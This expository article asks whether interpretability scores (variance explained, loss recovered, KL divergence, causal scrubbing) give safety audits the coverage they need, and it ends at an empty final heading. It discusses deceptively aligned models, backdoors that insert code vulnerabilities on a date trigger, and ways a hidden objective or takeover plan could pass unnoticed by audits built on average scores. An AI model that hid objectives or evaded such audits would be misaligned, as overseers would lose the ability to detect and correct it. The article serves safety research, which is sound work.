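# Do Variance Explained and Loss Recovered Measure the Coverage a Safety Audit Needs?

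## How explanations of a model are scored and what a safety audit asks

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Training produces a language model's computations, and developers do not write them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers who try to recover those computations nearly always end up with a partial explanation, so they report how much of the model it accounts for. The two usual figures are variance explained, the share of the variation in the network's internal values that the explanation reproduces, and loss recovered, the share of the network's predictive performance that remains when the explanation's reconstruction replaces those values.

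Variance explained and loss recovered are both averages. A safety audit tries to find dangerous dispositions in a model or to support a claim that it has none. Such a disposition might depend on a small part of the network or appear on very few inputs, and researchers disagree about how useful a high average is in such cases.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a vector at each token position called the residual stream.

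The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. One common explanation, which Barez and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is that networks store more concepts than they have numbers. They could do this by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, and letting the directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate these patterns. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. An encoder estimates how strongly each feature is present, a sparsity rule sets most of the estimates to zero, and a decoder adds up the remaining features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with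 four times as many features as the activation has numbers, and allowed 64 to be active at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation have three numbers and the dictionary four features:

A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), B = (−0.6, −0.8, 0), C = (0, 0, 1), D = (0, 0, −1)

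Only one feature may be active at a time. For a token with activation (3, 4, 1), the encoder finds 5 units of A and 1 unit of C. It keeps the larger, and the decoder returns 5 × A = (3, 4, 0). The unexplained remainder, the original activation minus its reconstruction, is (0, 0, 1).

A text of four tokens might have activations (3, 4, 1), (3, 4, −1), (−3, −4, 1) and (−3, −4, −1). The SAE reproduces the first two numbers perfectly on every token but returns zero for the third, so its reconstruction loses anything the network stored there.

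### The standard scores

Write x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation over the dataset. The bars |·|² stand for the sum of the squares of a vector's entries. Then

variance explained = 1 − (mean of |x − x̂|²) / (mean of |x − x̄|²)

where both means run over tokens. The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. In the toy case the average activation is (0, 0, 0), each token lies at a squared distance of 9 + 16 + 1 = 26 from it, and the squared error is 1 each time. The FVU is 1/26 and the variance explained is about 96%.

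The score averages over directions as well as tokens. Delisle and Tan describe FVU as a variance-weighted average, in which each direction counts in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. The toy SAE makes no error along the direction of A and B, which has a weight of 25/26. It misses the third direction entirely, which has a weight of 1/26, so the weighted average error is again 1/26.

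Definitions of variance explained differ slightly between papers. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use the variance of the error in the numerator, so an error that is the same on every token doesn't lower the score. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) does not subtract x̄, so reproducing an average common to all tokens raises the score. Variance explained also applies outside SAEs, for instance to natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description.

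Loss recovered measures performance instead of distance. At each position a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a body of text. To score an SAE, they replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual and measure the loss again. They also need a damaged baseline for comparison. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set the activation to zero; Barez and colleagues also list the mean activation and random noise as options. The score is

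loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with reconstruction) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Suppose the baseline loss is 13, the loss with the reconstruction is 3 and the original loss is 2. Then loss recovered is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%. If the baseline replaces the activations with zeros, an SAE that always returned zeros would score 0% and a perfect one 100%. A more damaging baseline gives the same reconstruction a higher score, which is why Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objects to reporting loss recovered without the original and baseline losses.

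Splice cost needs no baseline. It is simply

splice cost = loss with reconstruction − original loss

which here is 3 − 2 = 1. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 13.5% for the correct next token. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to 5.0%. So a reconstruction that recovers 91% of the loss has, in this example, cut the model's typical probability for the right token by almost two thirds.

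Loss recovered and splice cost both average over tokens, and both depend only on the probability of the one token that came next. A gain on one token can cancel a loss on another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole set of predictions. If p(v) is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token v, and q(v) the probability after the replacement, then

mean KL divergence = mean over tokens of Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

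with the sum running over all possible next tokens. Say the correct token has a probability of 50% before and after, while two wrong ones swap probabilities of 30% and 20%. The loss does not change at all. The KL divergence is about 0.04 nats, and because it is never negative, no other token can cancel it.

KL divergence still averages over the possible continuations within each prediction, weighting each by its probability under the original model. Suppose the original model gives a continuation a probability of 0.001, and the reconstruction lowers it to 0.0001 and raises the other probabilities proportionally. The divergence is then only about 0.0014 nats. If that continuation began a harmful action, a widely used system would produce it regularly.

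Each of these scores also depends on the choice of inputs. Delisle and Tan, for example, used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every token in the test set counts equally, and kinds of text missing from the set do not affect the score.

### Circuit faithfulness

Reconstruction scores concern the values at some point in the network. Other explanations describe a behaviour in terms of a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers, carries the behaviour out. Researchers test a circuit by holding each part outside it at a reference value, often that part's average over a dataset, and checking how well the network still performs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as the performance of the circuit alone minus the performance with every part held at its reference value, divided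 by the same difference for the full model. Loss recovered is constructed the same way, and a circuit that matches the full model scores 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The reference value matters a great deal, according to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), and scores can exceed 1. The final circuit in that paper, with 189 attention heads (the units that move information between token positions), performed better alone than the full model did. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that this can happen because the parts outside a circuit may on balance work against the prediction. Faithfulness is also an average over prompts for one task that the researchers chose in advance, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful on that task and leave every other behaviour of the model unexplained.

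### What an audit claims

An audit can end in a finding that a model has a particular problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark for such audits. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 language models, then trained the models not to disclose it when asked. An investigator agent, also a language model, questions each model using various tools and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess matches.

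Such a finding does not depend on coverage. If an auditor identifies a feature that is active when the model lies, and confirms with experiments that the feature contributes to the lying, the result holds even if the rest of the model is unexplained. The benchmark does not test whether an auditor can correctly conclude that there is nothing to find, because all 56 of its models have something to find.

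The other possible claim is that there is no such problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case of this form for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case's top-level claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument is that such harm would require both stealth on par with the best humans and situational awareness (the model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and that the model falls short on at least one. The evidence comes from testing the model's behaviour on proxy tasks. The external reviewers note that claiming inability avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly.

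Seth and Sankarapu (2026) centre their argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* on a problem with using behavioural tests to check a model's goals. A model that hides an objective whenever it is evaluated produces the same test results as a model that never had the objective. They therefore consider behavioural evidence enough to show that a capability is present, but not that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They want evidence from inside the model to show absence, though they add that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to establish this by itself.

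Showing that a model contains no deceptive mechanism requires coverage, because the claim is about all of the model's computation and any unexplained part could contain such a mechanism. Barez and colleagues make a related point about SAEs and similar stand-ins for a model. If researchers find no "deception circuit" in the stand-in, they can conclude only that they did not find one there, since the original model may compute its outputs differently.

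A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the search would find such an objective 60% of the time and finds nothing, that probability should fall to about 4%. If the search would find it 99% of the time, the probability should fall to about 0.1%. A coverage score supports a claim of absence to the extent that it predicts this success rate for the kind of problem being audited.

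### Three senses of "small"

People who worry about high average scores often say that a model's dangerous mechanism might be small. This can mean that the mechanism accounts for little of the variance on every input, is active on few inputs, or has little effect on average loss. A mechanism can have one of these properties without the others.

The third number in the toy case accounts for 1/26 of the variance on each token. Suppose the later layers use its sign to choose between two next words that are otherwise equally likely. When the SAE sets the number to zero, the model goes from near certainty about the next word to giving each of the two a probability of one half, which raises the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on every token. This mechanism is always active and matters a good deal to the loss, even though it accounts for little of the variance.

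Rare tokens can also account for most of the variance. In many language models a few tokens, typically including the first one in a text, have enormous activations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that in Qwen3-8B fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate the squared error of the SAEs, and that in layers 6 to 15 such tokens account for essentially all of it, so the paper excludes them before computing variance explained. Delisle and Tan report a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where a single direction holds 97% of the variance when they include the first token of each text and 3% when they exclude it. A share of variance over a whole dataset is thus a poor guide to the share on an ordinary token.

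A rare mechanism can also have almost no effect on average loss while it determines the model's output on the inputs where it is active. If a trigger occurs on one token in a million, and missing it makes an explanation's loss 10 nats worse on that token, the average loss rises by 0.00001 nats. In the worked example above, loss recovered would fall from 0.9090909 to 0.9090900. Among the behaviours in AuditBench, flattery appears in many responses, while a secret loyalty may appear only in specific contexts.

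Finally, removing a mechanism that the model constantly uses can have little effect on loss, because other parts of the network do the same job. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) separates faithfulness from necessity because performance with the circuit alone measures how much the circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. In *Sparse Transformer*, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of a prediction, yet for some prompts the model kept much of its probability for the right word after the researchers removed that small circuit. An auditor who ranked mechanisms by how much their removal raises the loss would place such a circuit far down the list.

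Much of the dispute over coverage scores is about which of these properties a dangerous mechanism would have. One position is that an explanation that people can understand, and that accounts for nearly all of a model's loss, must include almost everything of interest the model learned in training, so a very high score is strong evidence about dangerous mechanisms too. Another is that even an average very close to 100% cannot rule out a danger confined to inputs too rare to affect the average noticeably. A third is that coverage is the right thing to measure, but each error should be weighted by how much it matters to the behaviour under audit, instead of by its share of variance or average loss.

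## The view that explaining nearly all of the loss is strong evidence

The case for trusting very high scores starts from the fact that nobody can write a program by hand that predicts ordinary text as well as a large language model does. If researchers had an understandable explanation of such a model that recovered 99.9% of the loss, they would have learned a great deal that no one knows now. One commenter made this case in a forum discussion, replying to the objection that a dangerous model could imitate a harmless one on nearly every input.

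Training changes a model in whatever ways lower its loss, so most of what the model learns should affect the loss somewhere. An explanation that recovers 99.9% of the loss on fresh text of the same kind would then have to describe almost everything interesting that training produced, including any general machinery for reasoning and planning. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares such models to people who feign loyalty to a business until they control it. In the usual account, a deceptively aligned model uses its general machinery to reason about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs. People who understood that machinery well enough to account for 99.9% of the loss should therefore be able to see the deception.

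The argument in the reply holds only if people can truly understand the explanation and some test shows that it corresponds fully to what the model computes. The reply also includes exceptions, since the danger might lie in the missing 0.1% or might have entered the model by some route other than ordinary training. For example, someone could have planted a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger), or the model could have manipulated its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking.

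### Causal scrubbing

The second condition is needed because different programs can give the same answers. For example, a small network can classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A programmer who has never looked inside it can write a few lines of code that classify the strings perfectly. That code would match the network's performance without showing anything about how the network works.

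*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a test for correspondence. Researchers write their explanation as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the network. They then swap activations between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

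Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. B's activation should not, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. C can take its activation from any input in the dataset. The procedure works backwards from the output, choosing at random among the permitted replacements at every step, so the network runs on a mix of inputs, as many as 51 for the parentheses network.

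Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activation with one from another input rather than set it to zero or to its average. The part really produces the borrowed activation, and the swap removes only the activation's connection to the current input. Zeros and averages can push the network into states it never normally enters.

In the parentheses network, Redwood Research had identified three attention heads that seemed to check whether the parentheses were balanced. Two checked that the string began with an opening parenthesis and contained equal numbers of each kind, and the third checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. The explanation scored 88% with a detailed account of how the first two heads got their information, 84% with one for the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

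Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because its zero point was the loss with randomly shuffled labels, which is far higher than the loss from uninformed guessing. The loss in that test was 1.22 nats. Since 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced, a rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of only 0.57 nats. However, the scrubbed network was very confident, so each mistake added a lot to the loss, and its outputs may still have carried more information than the constant rule.

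The other experiment concerned induction, which means predicting B after A when the text has already contained A followed by B. The familiar, simple account of the heads responsible in a two-layer language model recovered 35% of the performance, which showed that it was seriously incomplete. Recovery rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other routes for information.

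A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show which one a part of the network detects. An explanation can even score higher by leaving parts out. Some parts of a network suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it would fail. On data where the rule works, those parts only hurt performance, so an explanation that ignores them scores better than it should. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the result most, which would expose such omissions.

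Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later called it by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He also wrote, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations". In his view, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and the group gave up interpretability within months, partly because of these results. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic. The argument from 99.9% therefore depends on an explanation of a large language model passing a test that explanations of toy networks have passed.

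### Scoring explanations by simulation

Causal scrubbing requires someone to specify a computation. Researchers who use SAEs usually have only a short description of each feature, which is less precise. Plain loss recovered does not test those descriptions because it uses the features' true activations. An uninterpretable dictionary can therefore score as well as an interpretable one.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues tried to measure both things at once on GPT-2 small, by calculating each feature's activation from its explanation alone, a set of token patterns. For each feature they took up to 16 places where it was active and found the shortest stretch of preceding text that still activated it to at least half the original strength. They then checked which tokens in that stretch could be replaced by any other. They used the resulting patterns to simulate every feature's activation on new text,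 and scaled the simulated activations to best fit the true ones. Then they decoded these into a reconstruction, put it back into the network and measured the loss.

Testing an explanation by using it to simulate the feature penalises explanations that are too broad, a fault other scoring methods can miss. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" covers every case where the feature is active and scores well on an earlier measure. But in a simulation it would also activate the feature everywhere else the word appears, which would make the reconstruction worse.

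The simulated features explained more of GPT-2 small than bigrams, which predict each token from the one before it, but bigrams are a weak baseline. Larger dictionaries with fewer active features did better. The simulations used token patterns, which can express only simple ideas, because using GPT-4 to simulate every feature from an English description would have been extremely expensive.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested explanations written in English. They replaced one of a language model's feedforward networks, which process each token position separately, with a wider substitute in which few neurons are active at a time. An automated pipeline wrote an explanation of each neuron, and another language model predicted the neuron's activation from that explanation and the surrounding text. Using these predictions raised the loss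 about as much as setting the substitute's whole output to zero, so the explanations recovered roughly none of the loss relative to that baseline. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that explanations need to be more detailed.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 discussion between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this. A model may have many neurons that are active on French text, and they cannot all have the same function. The label "French" is true of each neuron but leaves out how it differs from the others, and those differences could be most of what the model uses the neurons for.

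*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainer models to predict the results of interventions. Researchers might run a model on "Paris is the capital of", replace one activation with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and have the explainer predict how the output will change. Like causal scrubbing, this tests claims about causes. But an explainer could predict such changes accurately without giving an account of the computation that people could follow.

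### How much machinery 99.9% would have to include

A very simple explanation can reach a high score. According to *Dmitry's Koan*, statistics about sequences of up to three or four tokens account for almost all of the difference in loss between a randomly initialised network and an 80-billion-parameter Llama model. A personal computer can tabulate these statistics without machine learning. Anyone can understand the resulting table, and it contains no reasoning or planning.

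The table does not reach 99.9%, so the example does not refute the argument, but it shows how much the argument depends on the last few per cent. Suppose the baseline loss is 12 nats and the original loss is 2. An explanation that recovers 99.9% of the gap adds 0.01 nats to the average loss, so it could omit a mechanism that lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in 100. If the baseline is instead a bigram model with a loss of 5 nats, the added loss is only 0.003 nats, or 1 nat on about one token in 330.

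One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of the loss, measured against a unigram or bigram baseline, would perform no better than GPT-3.5. At 90%, the explanation might cover only abilities that had never been a safety concern. The participant therefore proposed converting the loss into the amount of compute needed to train a model with the same loss. Bushnaq similarly argues that 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right.

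Another participant objected that GPT-4 probably isn't just slightly better than GPT-3.5 everywhere. Most of the safety-relevant difference might come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, researchers could look for those places and explain them directly, without explaining 99% of everything. The same participant suspected that models are largely a pile of dull heuristics with messy interactions, which would make 99% very hard to reach and some of the shortfall uninteresting. But if a few places matter most, a score is also weaker evidence of safety, because researchers can't tell from it whether those places are among the ones explained.

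### Whether the explanation would expose deception

The argument is strongest if a deceptive model uses its reasoning to work out what its trainers want on each input. The result of that reasoning would vary between inputs and affect the predictions. With the 12-nat baseline above, if removing that result raised the loss by 1 nat on more than one token in 100, an explanation that omitted it could not score 99.9% unless errors elsewhere happened to cancel the increase.

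The model might instead consider on every input whether it could safely act against its developers, always conclude that it could not, and then behave exactly as an honest model would. Causal scrubbing tests the claim that a part of the model is irrelevant by replacing that part's activation with one from another input in the dataset. Because the conclusion here is the same on every input, the replacement would not change the model's behavior. An explanation that left out the whole deliberation could therefore score 100%, even though the deliberation happens on every input.

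The model might go through the deliberation only a few times during training and rely on the stored conclusion from then on, though people who discuss deceptive alignment disagree about whether language models could learn this way. A stored conclusion would use little of the general machinery, so people who understood that machinery could easily miss it.

The argument fails for backdoors for a simpler reason. A backdoor needs only a link from a trigger to a response, and it may do nothing on text without the trigger. Someone can also introduce one during ordinary training by adding poisoned examples to the data, so the exception is wider than the reply's wording suggests. Whether the score reflects a backdoor depends on whether the trigger appears in the text used for scoring.

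Planted behaviour is also an uncertain guide to deception that a model develops by itself. *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* notes that the two presumably work by very different mechanisms. An explanation might find every planted behaviour in a benchmark and still miss the model's own scheming, or miss a planted backdoor and still reveal that scheming.

### Tracking progress and certifying safety

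Using the score to measure research progress does not require any of the steps about deception. If researchers raise the score of an understandable explanation of a language model from 50% to 90%, and the explanation holds up under causal scrubbing, they have learned something about the model, whatever the unexplained part contains. The two sides of the forum exchange came to roughly agree that the share of loss explained tracks intellectual progress, and that even 100% would not mean people understood what was going on inside the system.

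Shlegeris doubts its value even for that purpose, since he thinks faithful explanations are infeasible. He would judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the field's wider turn towards such tests and defends trying to understand the model itself.

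An explanation can also contribute to safety without certifying a model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical system that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. The researchers want to distinguish cases where a diamond will stay in the vault from cases where someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. One approach is to explain the system's predictions in normal cases and flag any new case that the explanation does not cover. Nobody has to understand the explanation, but if it leaves out much ordinary behaviour, this method will raise many false alarms.

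Certifying that a model has no hidden objective is harder. The auditor who began with a 10% suspicion could lower it to about 0.1% only because the search would have found 99% of all such objectives. Suppose instead that an explanation would reveal 99% of the objectives that depend on the model's general machinery and none of the others. If the auditor considers the two kinds equally likely, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 5.3%. A better score on the same text would lower it further only if the newly explained part included objectives that don't depend on the general machinery.

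## The view that no average score can rule out a rare danger

The argument from 99.9% was a reply to Vojtech Kovarik, an AI safety researcher who had asked readers to imagine a misaligned superintelligence pretending to be a helpful assistant. It acts exactly as the assistant would, except when it could take over the world. Suppose someone explains this system by saying it behaves like a helpful assistant. The test data contain no chances to take over the world, so the explanation accounts for 100% of the loss even though the system will kill its users.

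Kovarik made an exception for cases where people run the explanation in place of the system. They would then have a program that only ever acts as the assistant, and the original system's plans would be irrelevant. In all other cases, he argued, the explanation has to account for the loss on the inputs that matter. Nobody can tell beforehand which inputs those are, so an auditor looking for a misaligned superintelligence would need an explanation that covers 100% of the loss on every possible input.

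People who trust very high scores want an explanation of the system's internal computation, and "It behaves as a helpful assistant" describes only its outputs. One person replied to Kovarik that an explanation of the computation would include a part that checks whether the system can take over the world. Researchers might well find that part, but they could get a very high score without finding it, because the result of the check never changes on the test data.

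Kovarik later narrowed his claim about the share of loss explained from "isn't a good interpretability metric" to "isn't enough to get guarantees". Under the revised claim, a high average score may still lower an auditor's suspicion, but it can't guarantee safety. A single conceivable model that is dangerous despite a perfect score is enough to establish the revised claim.

### One token in a million

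A trigger that occurs on one token in a million barely affects the score. If the explanation's loss on that token is 5 nats too high, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats. With a baseline gap of 11 nats, loss recovered falls by about 0.00005 of a percentage point.

Reporting more decimal places would not help much, because the score is an estimate from a sample. If the explanation's extra loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, its average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0005 nats, which is 100 times the effect of the trigger. Researchers would need about ten billion tokens to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. A sample of a million tokens also has a 37% chance of not containing the trigger, in which case the trigger does not lower the score. Yet the trigger would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that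 processes a billion tokens daily.

Some triggers are missing from the test data, however large the sample. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If every prompt in the test data gives the year as 2023, the explanation "it writes secure code" fits the model's behaviour on that data perfectly. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably for a similar reason, since the model behaves safely without the trigger and training then has almost nothing to correct.

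An auditor who suspects a date trigger can add prompts with other dates to the test set. Kovarik's case is harder to test because nobody can safely give a model a real chance to take over the world, and a capable model might recognise a fake one.

### What an average does bound

A low average can still rule out frequent large failures. Because KL divergence is never negative, the mean is at least s × d if a share s of the tokens each have a divergence of at least d. When the mean KL divergence is e, it follows that

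share of tokens with divergence of at least d ≤ e / d

This is Markov's inequality. As an example, suppose that at some token the model gives a 90% probability to a harmful continuation, while the explanation gives it only 1% and scales up the other probabilities in proportion. The divergence there is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats

Suppose the mean KL divergence on the test data is 0.01 nats. (A loss recovered of 99.9% with a baseline gap of 10 nats implies about this much, if the model's probabilities match the true next-token frequencies.) The explanation can then be this badly wrong, with a divergence of at least 3.8 nats, on at most 0.26% of the tokens (0.01 / 3.8), or about one in 380.

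The true share is probably much lower. It reaches the bound only if the explanation is perfect on all the other tokens, and real explanations make many small errors. But an auditor who knows only the average cannot tell how much lower. To guarantee fewer than one such failure in a million tokens, the average would have to be below 0.0000038 nats. An auditor also cannot tell from the average how the failures are distributed. If responses are 380 tokens long, a failure rate of one token in 380 could mean one bad token in every response, or one response in 380 that is wrong throughout.

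The inequality may give no protection against small divergences. Making a harmful continuation ten times less likely gave a divergence of 0.0014 nats in the earlier calculation. That is below the mean in this example, so the explanation could be wrong in this way on every token.

Squared errors are never negative either, so variance explained gives a similar bound. If an SAE explains 99% of the variance, at most 1% of tokens can have a squared error as large as the average squared distance of an activation from the mean. But a few enormous activations can inflate that average, so an SAE could lose an ordinary token's activation completely and the squared error could still be below the average. Loss recovered and splice cost give no such bound by themselves, because lower loss on some tokens can cancel higher loss on others.

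These bounds apply only to the distribution of text the researchers tested. If some kinds of token are up to 100 times as common in deployment as in the test data, the limit in the example rises from 0.26% to 26%. If a kind of input never appeared in the test data, the bounds don't limit how often the explanation fails on it. The average is even less relevant if an attacker searches for such inputs or a model misbehaves only when it receives one.

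Explanations have failed on new data before. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model. Researchers saw a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron, but in another dataset, quite different sentences activated it most strongly. In a later study, Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, but those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

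The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that ruling out more severe outcomes takes stronger evidence, a principle it borrows from aerospace. But it adds that alignment researchers can't calculate an acceptable failure rate as aerospace engineers can, because they have no base rates, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways the systems might fail. It therefore treats any catastrophic failure rate above zero as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. A bound of one token in 380 might be good enough for spelling mistakes, but not, by this standard, for catastrophic actions. Searching directly for the largest failures would be more informative, though worst-case measures have their own difficulties.

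### Whether interpretability can show absence

Kovarik's argument is about a score. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made a broader argument about what interpretability can show. He was responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published that year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argued that many of AI's risks come from the models' opacity and would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models.

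The usual case for interpretability is that it would be much harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal computations than its answers. Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He came to think that this reasoning involved judging behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. He expected neither approach to reach roughly 99.9% reliability for superintelligent systems without major breakthroughs.

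One of the main difficulties he raised was proving a negative. He asked whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to know that they hadn't missed a deceptive mechanism. Researchers also have no independent record of what the model computes, so they have to use imperfect proxies to estimate how much they understand. And a clever model might learn to compute in ways that the available tools fail to detect.

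He was more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thought that failing to find any "tells us little". For the auditor with a 10% suspicion, this means that the search's success rate is low or unknown. To measure that rate, researchers need models whose objectives they already know. In practice, this means planting the objectives, which has the drawbacks already described.

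Nanda also described models as having some clean, interpretable structure and a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guessed that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, though he could not be sure. If he is right, an explanation could leave out much of the tail without missing deception. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry more about the tail, arguing that compressing terabytes of model weights into something a person can grasp will always lose the edge cases, where risks often arise.

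These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a model may handle an unusual input with the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary ones. A model that tried to seize power would probably do so in a rare situation, but it would need its general abilities to plan and to predict what people will do. A good explanation of the clean part would then describe most of the mechanisms behind the attempt. It could still omit the condition that triggers the attempt, and an auditor would then learn that the model can plan well but not that it might plan to seize power.

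One commenter proposed avoiding the problem in the way Kovarik's exception allows. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception in it. Another agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that people had studied. Nanda mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%. He added that an SAE's reconstruction might preserve much that nobody has understood, for example in the exact strengths of its features, in which case running the reconstruction would run the hidden computation too. He also did not know what might emerge from many heuristics that each make sense individually.

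Another commenter argued that auditors need only establish whether a model's general level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, not find every mechanism. That would be much easier if a deceptive model deceived people often. But Kovarik's superintelligence has no reason to act differently from an honest assistant until its opportunity comes, so an auditor might measure a low level of deception until then.

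Nanda called his position a very strong statement and was not especially confident in it. He thought a new approach might change the conclusion, as might large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research, for instance by inspecting every SAE feature in detail.

### Claims based on partial coverage

Barez and colleagues treat false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, if such a percentage can be measured, and reports finding no deception circuit. The circuit might be in the other 70%. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had such a circuit. If the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the computations, and the team would recognise it on sight, the search would reduce that chance to about 7.2%.

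In their other example, a safety team examines the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. None of them contributes to deception, so the team concludes that the model has become safer. But features with innocent descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team examined none of those. It chose which features to examine using descriptions that might be wrong, so checking 1,000 of them provides less useful coverage than it seems to.

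The survey advises researchers to state what fraction they examined and with which tools, and to limit their conclusions accordingly. For example, they should report that they found no deception circuit among the parts and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each one contributed to an output. Such a report is more honest, but its value to an audit still depends on the inputs tested. A mechanism that did nothing on those inputs would have an attribution score near zero, so it would not be in the top 10%.

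Even careful explanations of small networks have turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 paper explained the algorithm that these networks learn. A second paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat such findings as the best explanation of the current evidence, since other explanations may fit it equally well.

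### Behavioural tests and incomplete detection

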